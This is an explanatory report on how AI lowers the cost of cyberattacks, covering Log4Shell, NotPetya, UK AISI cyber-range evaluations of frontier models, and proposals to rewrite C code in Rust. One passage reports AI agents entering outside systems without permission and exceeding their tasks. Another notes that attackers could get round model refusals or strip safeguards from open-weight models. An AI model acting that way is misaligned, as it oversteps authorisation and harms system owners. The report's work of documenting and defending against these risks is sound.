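# Investing in Secure Computing and Cyber Defence Before Transformative AI

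## Why computers are insecure and what fixing them involves

Computer security means keeping computers doing what their owners intend when attackers try to make them do something else. It covers phones and laptops, but also machines most people never see, such as the controllers in water plants, the servers behind hospitals and payment systems, and the equipment of the telephone network. Security specialists call these less visible systems critical infrastructure because their failure would endanger life or the economy. Nearly all of them run software that contains mistakes, some of which attackers can use to get in. AI systems have recently become good at finding such mistakes. Several groups of researchers and officials therefore want governments and companies to spend heavily on security now, before AI becomes much more powerful.

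They usually call that more powerful AI "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He was writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The organisation later stressed, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, that he meant a change well beyond what people usually mean by a "transformative technology". It had put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10% or more, an estimate it acknowledged in the same note was very contentious.

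Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system of any design could qualify. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contrasts the term with older ones such as "artificial general intelligence", which focus on systems that resemble people or can do nearly everything. An AI system could upend computer security while its wider effects fall far short of an industrial revolution, so defenders may face this problem well before transformative AI arrives, if it ever does.

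### The life of a flaw

Suppose that fifteen years ago a volunteer wrote a small program for opening image files and put it online. Each step in this example is common. The program is a library, meaning that programmers can build it into their own products. It is also open source, meaning that anyone may read, copy and change the code. The volunteer who looks after it is called its maintainer.

An image file begins with a few numbers that give the size of the picture. The library reads them, sets aside enough memory for a picture of that size and copies the picture into it. The volunteer left out a check that the file contains no more data than those numbers indicate. When it does contain more, the library keeps copying past the end of the space and overwrites whatever the computer stored next to it. Ordinary pictures never cause this, but a picture crafted for the purpose can overwrite the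 record of which instruction the computer should carry out next. Whoever sent the picture can then make the computer run their own instructions. The missing check is a vulnerability, a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use to make it do what its owner forbids. The crafted picture is an exploit, a working method of attack that uses the vulnerability.

The volunteer could make this mistake because the library is written in C, an old and fast language that leaves programmers to keep track of memory themselves. Languages such as Java and Rust have memory safety, which means they prevent programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch. In those languages, the same oversight would have produced an error message and perhaps a crash, and the attacker would have gained little.

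Meanwhile, a browser company, a phone manufacturer and a firm that makes hospital scanners build the library into their products. The developer of a second library, which produces PDF documents, also builds it in, and that second library goes into several thousand more products. None of them has to tell the volunteer. After a decade, the missing check is in machines whose owners have never heard of the library.

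If attackers are the first to find a flaw, it is a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix existed when attackers first knew of it or used it. If a researcher finds it first and follows coordinated disclosure, they tell the maintainer privately and keep the flaw secret for a period called an embargo, so that a fix can exist before the public knows. The maintainer then triages the report, which means checking that the flaw is real, judging how bad it is, and deciding whether it comes before other reports. Volunteers do this in their spare time, and some of the reports turn out to be wrong.

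The repair, called a patch, is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. It may be one line long, and most of the labour lies in making sure that it does not break the products that use the library. When the patch is released, the flaw receives a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies these entries into its National Vulnerability Database. Its analysts used to aim to add details to every entry, including a severity score and a list of affected products, and security teams rely on those details to decide what to fix first.

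That service no longer has enough analyst time. NIST (2026) reported that submissions of new flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in early 2026 were nearly a third higher than the year before. Its staff added details to almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Since 15 April 2026 the agency has listed every flaw but analysed only those that meet its priority criteria. It admits that the criteria may miss some serious flaws, and invites users to write in about them.

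A patch protects a machine only once somebody installs it. In the invented case, the browser updates itself within days. The phone manufacturer sends the fix to recent models but not to old ones. The PDF library's maintainers must adopt the new version, and then every manufacturer whose product contains the library must update that product. The hospital scanners may never get the fix. Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, an essay by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, lists the usual reasons: the responsible staff have forgotten the system exists, the manufacturer has gone out of business, regulation makes it difficult to change a medical device, or nobody has time to test the update. Fifteen years later, the exploit still works on the few machines that run the volunteer's original code.

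### Log4Shell

A real flaw of 2021, which the press called Log4Shell, followed much the same course with less luck. It was in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to keep a log of what they have done. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government had set up to study major cyber incidents, reconstructed the history as its first case in *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

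In July 2013 a user submitted code for a new feature, and the Log4j team accepted it. The feature let a log message contain an instruction to look something up on another computer, but had no protection against a computer that an attacker controlled. Programs often log text that strangers type, so an attacker could enter a line of text in a login box, for example, and the server would fetch a program from the attacker's machine and run it. Java's memory safety did not prevent this, because the library never overran its memory and was carrying out a look-up as its developers intended. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the problem. The Board thought that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have, but the volunteers of 2013 had no way to get one.

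An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. Apache considered an embargo impractical for such widely used software, and its developers discussed the fix publicly, as open-source projects commonly do. They tagged a trial version of the fix on 6 December. Three days later, a Chinese security firm posted a partly redacted picture of a working exploit on the messaging service WeChat. The Board thought it reasonable to guess, but could not verify, that the firm or someone connected with it had worked out the flaw from the trial version. Reports of attacks followed at once, and Apache brought its release forward to 10 December. Log4Shell was therefore a zero-day, since attacks were reported about a day before the fix was released. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database rated its severity 10 out of 10. Within five days, the internet company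 Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploit attempts per second.

Defenders first had to find out where they were using Log4j. Apache keeps no list of its users, and the library is often inside a component of another component. Some organisations already had "software bills of materials", which list a product's components and are meant for this situation, but none of those the Board consulted reported using them to find vulnerable copies. As researchers examined Log4j more closely, they found further flaws, and Apache issued three more upgrades before the end of December, so teams that had patched promptly had to patch again.

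One US cabinet department told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, which is about a year's work for sixteen people. This delayed other work, including fixing other vulnerabilities. As of July 2022, the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4Shell, and it was somewhat surprised to find that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted. The rush to patch may have worked, or the experts may have overrated the danger. The available records don't show which, because many organisations did not collect information on attacks through Log4j and nobody was gathering reports centrally.

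The Board also expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, and later evidence supports this. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) reports about 300 million downloads of the library that year from Maven Central, the public archive of Java components that Sonatype maintains, and 13% of them still contained Log4Shell. Sonatype sells tools for managing such components, so it has an interest in raising alarm. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of exposed machines, since automated systems may fetch the same file many times. Even so, about 40 million downloads of a version with a notorious flaw, four years after the fix, suggest that many vulnerable copies are still in use. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) adds that about 95% of the vulnerable components that developers downloaded already had a safer version, while only about 0.5% had no fix.

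### Why the insecurity persists

Log4j shows some of the causes. Programmers reuse libraries because writing everything afresh would be slow and would probably introduce new mistakes, so thousands of products come to depend on a single volunteer project, and one flaw in it exposes them all. Old code also stays in use. A program that has run a factory for twenty years still works, while replacing it costs money now and may stop production. Similar concerns discourage even small updates. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) mentions that many firms reportedly avoid regular updates for fear of interfering with their software.

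Defenders are also at a disadvantage because they have to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. NotPetya, the attack that those three economists studied, is an example. It began on 27 June 2017 through a hidden entrance that attackers had planted in an accounting program that most firms operating in Ukraine used for their taxes. The malicious software then spread by itself from computer to computer with the help of EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had leaked that April. Microsoft had already released a patch against EternalBlue. But NotPetya could enter a single unpatched computer, collect the passwords in its memory, and use them to get into patched ones, so a company that had updated all but one of its computers could in principle lose them all.

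In February 2018, the British and American governments blamed Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack, which Russia denied (Fortune, 2018). The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days and put its losses at about $300 million. FedEx lost $400 million and the drug maker Merck about $670 million. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies as direct victims, with reported costs totalling roughly $1.8 billion. By a conservative estimate, those companies' customers lost about $7.3 billion in profits, four times as much. The journal version of *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) still found a fourfold effect. Most of the measured loss therefore fell on firms that had no say in their suppliers' security.

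Newman points out in an essay for the Center for AI Safety that even a perfect attacker could not break into a system without vulnerabilities, so the attacker's advantage depends on defenders' mistakes, which people can in principle fix. An intruder who gets past the first defence must also take further steps, and a watchful defender may notice any of them.

Newman is more pessimistic about the present. He holds that infrastructure failures are rare mainly because the states able to cause them have chosen not to, and he calls this a "cyberattack overhang". As evidence he cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign, reported by US agencies, to gain footholds in American infrastructure networks in preparation for later disruption. The campaign shows that capable attackers can get in and hold back, but not how much damage they could do if they stopped holding back, and the mild aftermath of Log4Shell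 is some reason for caution about the worst predictions. If Newman is right, though, AI that makes attacks cheaper would give the means of attack to people with less reason for restraint.

People who accept most of this history still disagree about what to do. Some would rewrite old code in memory-safe languages, so that mistakes like the one in the image library can no longer let an attacker in. Advocates of formal verification go further and want mathematical proof that the most important programs meet a written specification. Others would give vetted defenders the strongest AI models before anyone else, hoping they will find and patch the flaws first. A fourth group would start by securing AI developers, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run and retrain the system without paying to build it, as Karnofsky argues in 80,000 Hours' *15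 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). Some planners assume that some attacks will succeed regardless, and would rather pay for hospitals, water plants and payment systems that can keep running without their computers. Sceptics reply that AI is another reason to do ordinary security work properly, but that it doesn't justify treating the matter as an emergency.

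## How AI lowers the cost of attack

Most people who want more spending on security because of AI begin with what it costs to break into a computer. Attacks have needed scarce and expensive people, and AI can now do part of their work. Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Skilled labour limits attacks. Experts may need days or weeks to find an unknown flaw, build an exploit for it and work their way through an unfamiliar network, and there are not many such experts.
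2. AI supplies that labour cheaply, and an attacker can run as many copies at once as they can pay for.
3. Attacks that used to cost more than they brought in now pay.
4. Attackers can use a new AI model as soon as they get hold of it, while defenders must test and install every fix, so attackers benefit first.

Cheaper labour makes more attacks profitable. An attack is profitable on average when p × V > C, where p is the chance that it succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a criminal could extort $3,000 from a dental practice and would succeed one time in three, so that an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. If the work takes a specialist twenty hours at $100 an hour, each attempt costs $2,000 and the criminal has no reason to try. If an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, can do the same work for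 $50, each attempt makes $950 on average, and the criminal can try a thousand practices in the same week. The practices become worth attacking because the cost of labour has fallen, even though their computers are no weaker than before.

Researchers have measured how much of this labour AI can supply and, more roughly, what it costs. The evidence that skilled attackers are scarce comes from professional experience. That scarcity has never been absolute, because attackers can reuse tools written by more skilled ones, as those behind NotPetya did with EternalBlue. Nobody has yet measured how many more attacks are now profitable or how long a head start attackers get. People infer both from the economics of attack and the slowness of patching.

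### Early versions of the argument

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) gave two reasons why the world had got by with such insecure computers. Small companies escaped because attackers went after bigger ones, and states were developing the most sophisticated attacks but not yet seriously using them, a restraint that Newman later called an overhang. Peterson et al. then imagined attack software that could examine its target and find unknown flaws during the attack, whereas existing software could only try the exploits its makers had put in. They thought that current systems would not survive such attacks, which would no longer pass over small companies, and that the software would probably arrive before artificial general intelligence.

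They saw one benefit in that companies of every size would at last have a reason to build secure systems. But they doubted that a crisis would lead companies to do so. Most of the techniques for building far more secure computers had existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but a multi-trillion-dollar industry had been built without them. After a major breach, they expected frightened organisations to put more effort into familiar methods that do not work, because unfamiliar ones seem risky in an emergency. If they were right, the better methods need funding and users before the emergency comes.

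In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and colleagues (2018) focused on the labour that attacks require. One of their examples was phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into, for example, giving away a password. A criminal could send one crude message to a million people, or study a single person and write a convincing one, but would not have time to study a million people. They expected AI to ease this trade-off between scale and effectiveness. More people would then be able to attack, more often, and against targets that nobody had bothered with before.

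*12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) proposed public funding for research and development in defensive information security. The aim was to limit the unintended spread of dangerous models, so the proposal has more to do with protecting AI developers than with protecting water plants or hospitals. Muehlhauser added that even the broadest funding would help, but warned that none of the twelve ideas had received enough scrutiny. He worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of the AI developer Anthropic, but presented the list as his personal opinion.

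The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation for American policymakers, gives the clearest recent statement of the claim that attackers will benefit first. It argues that AI readily compresses an attacker's work, such as finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people, into fewer steps and less time. AI does less to shorten the work of defenders, who have to watch their systems, check alarms and coordinate repairs across several teams. The experts expect the advantage to move towards defenders in the longer run if defenders invest. These conclusions are expert judgement, and the experts acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs either kind of work.

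### Tests of AI's ability to attack

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often gets access to models before release. Its simpler tests are puzzles in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

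Such puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real intruder must combine many, so AISI built simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

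In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a rise from three to six could be luck alone. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before.

AISI also measures how quickly models are improving. It gives them a set of narrower tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This "time horizon" was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate for the period since late 2024 to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*), which is nearly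 sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

These estimates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set is now too easy to measure the limit of its ability. The tests also understate what attackers could do, because AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill AI use), far fewer than an attacker could buy. However, the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and results from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI on software work, imply a similar 4.2 months.

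The Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by large AI developers, maintains in *The AI Security Landscape* that the latest models continue a long trend and show no sudden jump. It notes that in early 2025 researchers extrapolated from past scores on a programming test and predicted, largely correctly, a rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. That test involves repairing ordinary software, so it is indirect evidence about attacks, and AISI's more direct tests did show a break from the trend, though perhaps a temporary one. A steady doubling every five or even eight months would also make attacks cheaper, so the disagreement matters mainly for how much time defenders have.

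The newest result is more worrying. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models solved AISI's most difficult range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network separates office, management and research systems, protects its internal traffic, and runs automatic protection software. Its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The testers told the models to gain administrator control of the research systems but gave them no advice on how to do it.

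Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI designed the test and had followed such models since 2023, so its wrong forecast is some evidence that progress has been faster than informed observers expected.

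In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI had already named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 edition of those rules, a model could reach that level by finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and building working exploits for them, without human help. OpenAI was judging its own product, which it also advertises as capable. Zero Energy gives the judgement some outside support, though only on a simulated network.

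### How test networks differ from defended ones

The Last Ones was an easy target by design. The model started inside the network, and nobody was monitoring it. AISI notes that the range also had no defensive software and that models were not penalised for actions that would trigger alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had gained access to them.

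Zero Energy removed some of these weaknesses and kept others. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no human or AI security team to respond to alarms. The machines lacked the latest updates, and AISI switched off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it gave them no passwords. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI listed these shortcomings itself and plans to correct the models' starting position in the next version.

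The absence of a security team probably matters most. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, and the models spent their time forming guesses, testing them and repairing their own tools. In a monitored company, many of those tests might have raised an alarm, and a good response to just one could have ended the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

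Other differences made the simulated network harder to attack than a real one. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines, while most real networks have many of both. Haigh thought it might well be more secure than many networks now in use. The lack of defenders also makes the test more realistic for the many organisations that have no security team on duty at night, or at all.

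AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable description of the models' ability, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve it. But the results are not a floor for attacks on a network with active defenders, where the same models could do worse. Models have also shown this ability outside simulations. In 2026, developers' own AI agents entered outside systems without permission, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) mentions several cases across the sector in which agents exceeded their task.

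### What the labour costs

A model that can do an expert's work lowers the cost of attack only if it is cheaper than the expert. In April it was not obvious that this was the case. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gives a list price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so an attempt that used the whole allowance would have cost at least $2,500. Since seven in ten attempts failed, each success would have cost more than $8,000, compared with about 20 hours of a human expert's time. Discounts for text that a model reads repeatedly could have made the actual cost much lower, but these figures don't clearly show that the model was dramatically cheaper than the expert.

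By December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security, and every run succeeded, so there were no failed attempts to pay for. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two ranges and the two companies' prices differ too much for an exact comparison, but $168 would buy very little of a specialist's time.

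Searching published code for flaws can cost less still. Many browsers, phones and video services depend on FFmpeg, a free program that decodes video and sound. It resembles the image library in the earlier example, with 1.5 million lines of C that people have been examining for two decades. In June 2026 a start-up called depthfirst reported that its AI agent had found 21 unknown flaws in FFmpeg, some dating from 2003, for about $1,000 of computing, or less than $50 a flaw. Anthropic's search of the same code with Mythos Preview cost roughly ten times as much and found a sixteen-year-old flaw.

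Attackers might not be able to repeat this at the same price. Depthfirst sells automated security work, so it benefits from reporting low figures, and the $1,000 covers computing but not the wages of the people who built the agent. Attackers would also have to triage the findings and do further work to turn a flaw into a reliable exploit, since many flaws only crash a program. One productive search is also weak evidence of the average cost of finding a flaw. FFmpeg is large, old and written in C, and the same money might find only one flaw or none in a better-maintained program.

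The price in a test also differs from what a criminal would pay. AISI tested both Astra models with their safeguards off, while the versions OpenAI sells are meant to refuse such work. An attacker would have to get round those refusals and the company's monitoring, or use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can withdraw such a model, and users can easily remove its safeguards. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on AISI's cyber tests by six to ten months in 2025 and by four to seven months in the latest comparison, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. They are also much cheaper to run.

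If that lag held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent leaps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. For example, the lag could grow if the newest abilities need more computing power than the makers of open models can afford. Still, even a lag of a year or two would be much shorter than the decade that the Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use.

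### From cheaper labour to more attacks

Evidence about models does not show how attackers will behave. Besides technical labour, the cost of an attempt, C, includes collecting the ransom, hiding the money and avoiding arrest, and AI may help less with these. If these other costs came to $1,000 for every attempt on the invented dental practice, the attack would lose money even if the agent cost only $50. The argument is strongest where breaking in makes up most of the expense, and weaker where the expensive part comes afterwards, such as understanding an unfamiliar power station well enough to damage it.

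States care less about profit, but they too have a limited number of experts and must choose between targets. Cheaper labour would let them maintain footholds in more networks at once. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The NCSC has also recorded more attacks using autonomous AI tools since September 2026, mostly simple ones exploiting old weaknesses, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

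Attackers have a head start because a mistake usually does them less harm than it does defenders. When an attacker's new tool fails, the attacker usually loses a little money and can try another target. A faulty patch can stop a hospital's scanner, so defenders have more reason to go slowly. Better AI on both sides does not remove this difference.

Yet attackers don't adopt new tools instantly either. They must obtain a capable model, build the software that directs it, get into a network and, as AISI notes in the passage Mathur quotes, avoid or outpace whoever is watching. Defenders can get the best models earlier if developers choose to give them access, they know their own systems, and a company can search a new program for flaws before anyone else has a copy. Software already in use is harder to protect. FFmpeg's maintainers can pay for the same $1,000 search as an attacker, but an attacker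 who finds the same flaw can use it until users have installed the patch.

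## The case for rewriting old code in safer languages

Defenders who hunt for flaws one by one have to find each flaw before attackers do. Some security engineers would rather make a whole class of flaw impossible, and their main target is the memory mistakes that C and C++ allow. *TRACTOR*, from the US military's research agency DARPA, describes a research programme, Translating All C to Rust, built on this view. After more than two decades of trouble with such mistakes, DARPA holds that tools for finding them are not enough and that programmers should use languages that reject unsafe programs before they run.

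Memory mistakes are worth eliminating because they cause so many vulnerabilities. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, attributes around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to memory mistakes. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory unsafety*, they also account for an overwhelming majority of the zero-days that Google's Project Zero team has tracked in real attacks. Neither figure covers break-ins through stolen passwords or deceived employees, which a safer language would not prevent.

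### How Rust protects memory

Suppose a program keeps a five-letter greeting in memory and shows a visitor as many letters of it as they ask for. In C, the important lines could look like this, where `n` is the number the visitor typed and `putchar` displays one letter:

```c
char greeting[5] = "HELLO";
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    putchar(greeting[i]);
```

If the visitor types 5, they see HELLO. C does not check that the greeting has only five letters, so if they type 10, the loop also displays whatever the computer stored in the next five places. If that is the password TULIP, the visitor sees HELLOTULIP. The program doesn't crash, and its owner may never find out.

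Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, was a mistake of this kind. OpenSSL had five core developers at the time. Bradley and Sastry count at least half a million affected servers and put the cleanup cost at $500 million or more.

The same loop in Rust displays HELLO and then stops the program, because Rust checks each position against the length of the greeting as the program runs. The password stays secret, but an attacker who can repeatedly trigger this crash may put the program out of service.

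Rust catches another common mistake before the program runs. A C program may finish with a picture and release its memory, which the computer then reuses for a password. If another part of the program later tries to read the picture, it reads the password instead. Rust prevents this through ownership. Each piece of data has one owner in the program, and Rust releases the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but may not change it while another part is reading it. The compiler, which turns a programmer's text into something a computer can run, rejects any program that could use borrowed data after its memory is released. Java also prevents the mistake, but does extra work while the program runs, whereas Rust gives programmers roughly the speed and control that led them to choose C.

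Rust does not prevent logic errors. A memory-safe program can still fail to check a user's password, and the Log4Shell vulnerability was in code written in Java, which is also memory-safe. Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe" when they need to do something the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library. A mistake inside such a block can corrupt memory much as it would in C.

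### The Great Refactor

Rewriting old code has usually cost too much to consider. Bradley and Sastry say that converting even a medium-sized C program would typically take several person-years from Rust experts, who are scarce and expensive. They think AI has changed this, because models now write good Rust and human review has become the slow part. They propose rewriting 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030 for about $100 million.

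They would give the work to a focused research organisation, a non-profit with one technical goal and a limited life, here three to five years. They also considered a new government team and another DARPA project, but thought an independent body could more easily hire good people, take private money and change direction as AI improved. In the proposal's summary they ask the US government for the whole $100 million, but in the detailed recommendations they ask for $50–75 million of public money and expect companies such as Google and Microsoft to contribute 30–40% of the total.

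The organisation would choose libraries that a lot of software depends on, that few people maintain, and that have enough tests to show whether a translation behaves like the original. These criteria conflict somewhat, because a library maintained by one overworked volunteer is less likely to have thorough tests. The organisation would probably start with code that reads files and messages from untrusted sources, since such code has produced some of the worst security flaws.

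The itemised budget is $98.15 million over five years, or about a dollar a line. Staff account for $69.9 million, grants to maintainers for $10 million, and AI use for only $5 million. The staff include fifteen Rust engineers to validate translations. Each would be responsible for about 1.3 million lines a year, or more than 5,000 every working day, which is faster than anyone can read code closely. The plan therefore depends on automatic checks to validate nearly all the code, so that the engineers review only the doubtful parts.

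Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that an exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million, and that fixing any vulnerability costs $3,000. The average vulnerability therefore costs 0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000. To save $2 billion, the rewrite would have to remove about 74,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, or one for every 1,350 lines.

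That saving depends mostly on how often attackers exploit a flaw. If the true rate were 0.05%, the same 74,000 vulnerabilities would cost about $400 million, still four times the budget. The saving could be much larger than $2 billion, because one flaw in a popular library can harm thousands of organisations at once, as Heartbleed did. But it would be smaller than estimated if users kept the old versions or the translations contained new flaws, because the estimate treats all 100 million lines as secured.

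There is no public sign that the US government has funded the organisation. In 2026 Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, took up the idea and called for a $1 billion "Great Refactor Fund", funded mainly by AI companies. According to the security vendor ReversingLabs, she wants it to map and test a billion lines of open-source code by the end of 2028, harden the riskiest 250 million, and "modernize, formally validate, or continuously secure" at least 100 million, so some of that code could stay in C. Her fund is also still a proposal. In *Let's Coordinate Before We Raise Another Billion Dollars*, Shimel (2026) replied that existing efforts should work together first. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told ReversingLabs that AI might introduce new flaws while fixing old ones, making the work endless.

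### Translating C with AI

Existing tools can convert C to Rust mechanically. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, the project page of another team in DARPA's programme, describes their output as unsafe and long-winded, so it keeps much of the danger of the original. Translating with an AI model alone causes other problems, including code that does not compile and code that the model has made up. DARPA wants translations as good as those a skilled Rust developer would write.

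Intel's tool for the programme, IDEAS, uses an AI model only to translate individual functions and data structures from C into Rust. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) explains that ordinary software analyses the C program and works through it piece by piece, starting with the pieces on which the others depend. For each piece, it gives the model the original code, the relevant Rust written so far, and examples of how the rest of the program uses that piece. The tool then compiles the model's Rust version under a setting that forbids unsafe blocks, and prompts the model to try again if that fails.

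Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing, so the tool next tests whether the Rust behaves the same way as the original C. It adds a wrapper that lets the remaining C code call the new Rust, replaces the original piece with the Rust, and runs the program's tests on the combined code. If a test fails, the model translates the piece again from scratch. A Rust developer can then review the result and make it easier to read.

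MIT Lincoln Laboratory assembled 80 small C projects for DARPA, each with 150 to 3,000 lines and some awkward use of memory. With feedback from tests, IDEAS produced translations that passed every test for 75 of the projects using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for 70 using GPT-5.4. Without that feedback, the figures were 73 and 63. These success rates are high, but some projects had only one test, and passing it means little.

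Arvinte and Cornelius also tried a larger program built on libgit2, a library for tracking changes to files, this time deliberately leaving out the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 translated about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust for roughly $2,500, an average of 55 cents for each of some 4,600 pieces. The result compiled and contained no unsafe blocks. The help command worked, but others crashed immediately, partly because the model had left several file functions as empty stand-ins that satisfied the compiler. A developer with an AI assistant then spent eight hours and $6.50 on repairs. After that, the program ran an official benchmark without crashing, and one command that had crashed gave exactly the right output. The low cost of repair is encouraging, but these results don't establish that the other commands were correct.

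Many old libraries lack good tests, so Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write some. On 68 of the small projects, its tests covered an average of 88% of the branches (the points where a program can go one way or another) and cost about $13 per project. IDEAS did as well with these tests as with the experts' tests. No project in this experiment was longer than 3,500 lines, and Arvinte and Cornelius expect that codebases with millions of lines would need a different design.

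Google has tried the approach on giflib, a C library for reading GIF images that is similar to the invented image library. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how its security team used AI to rewrite giflib in Rust and tested the result with differential fuzzing, which gives both versions the same large set of generated inputs and looks for any difference in behaviour. The Rust version was as fast as the original, but InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) adds that people still had to oversee the translation.

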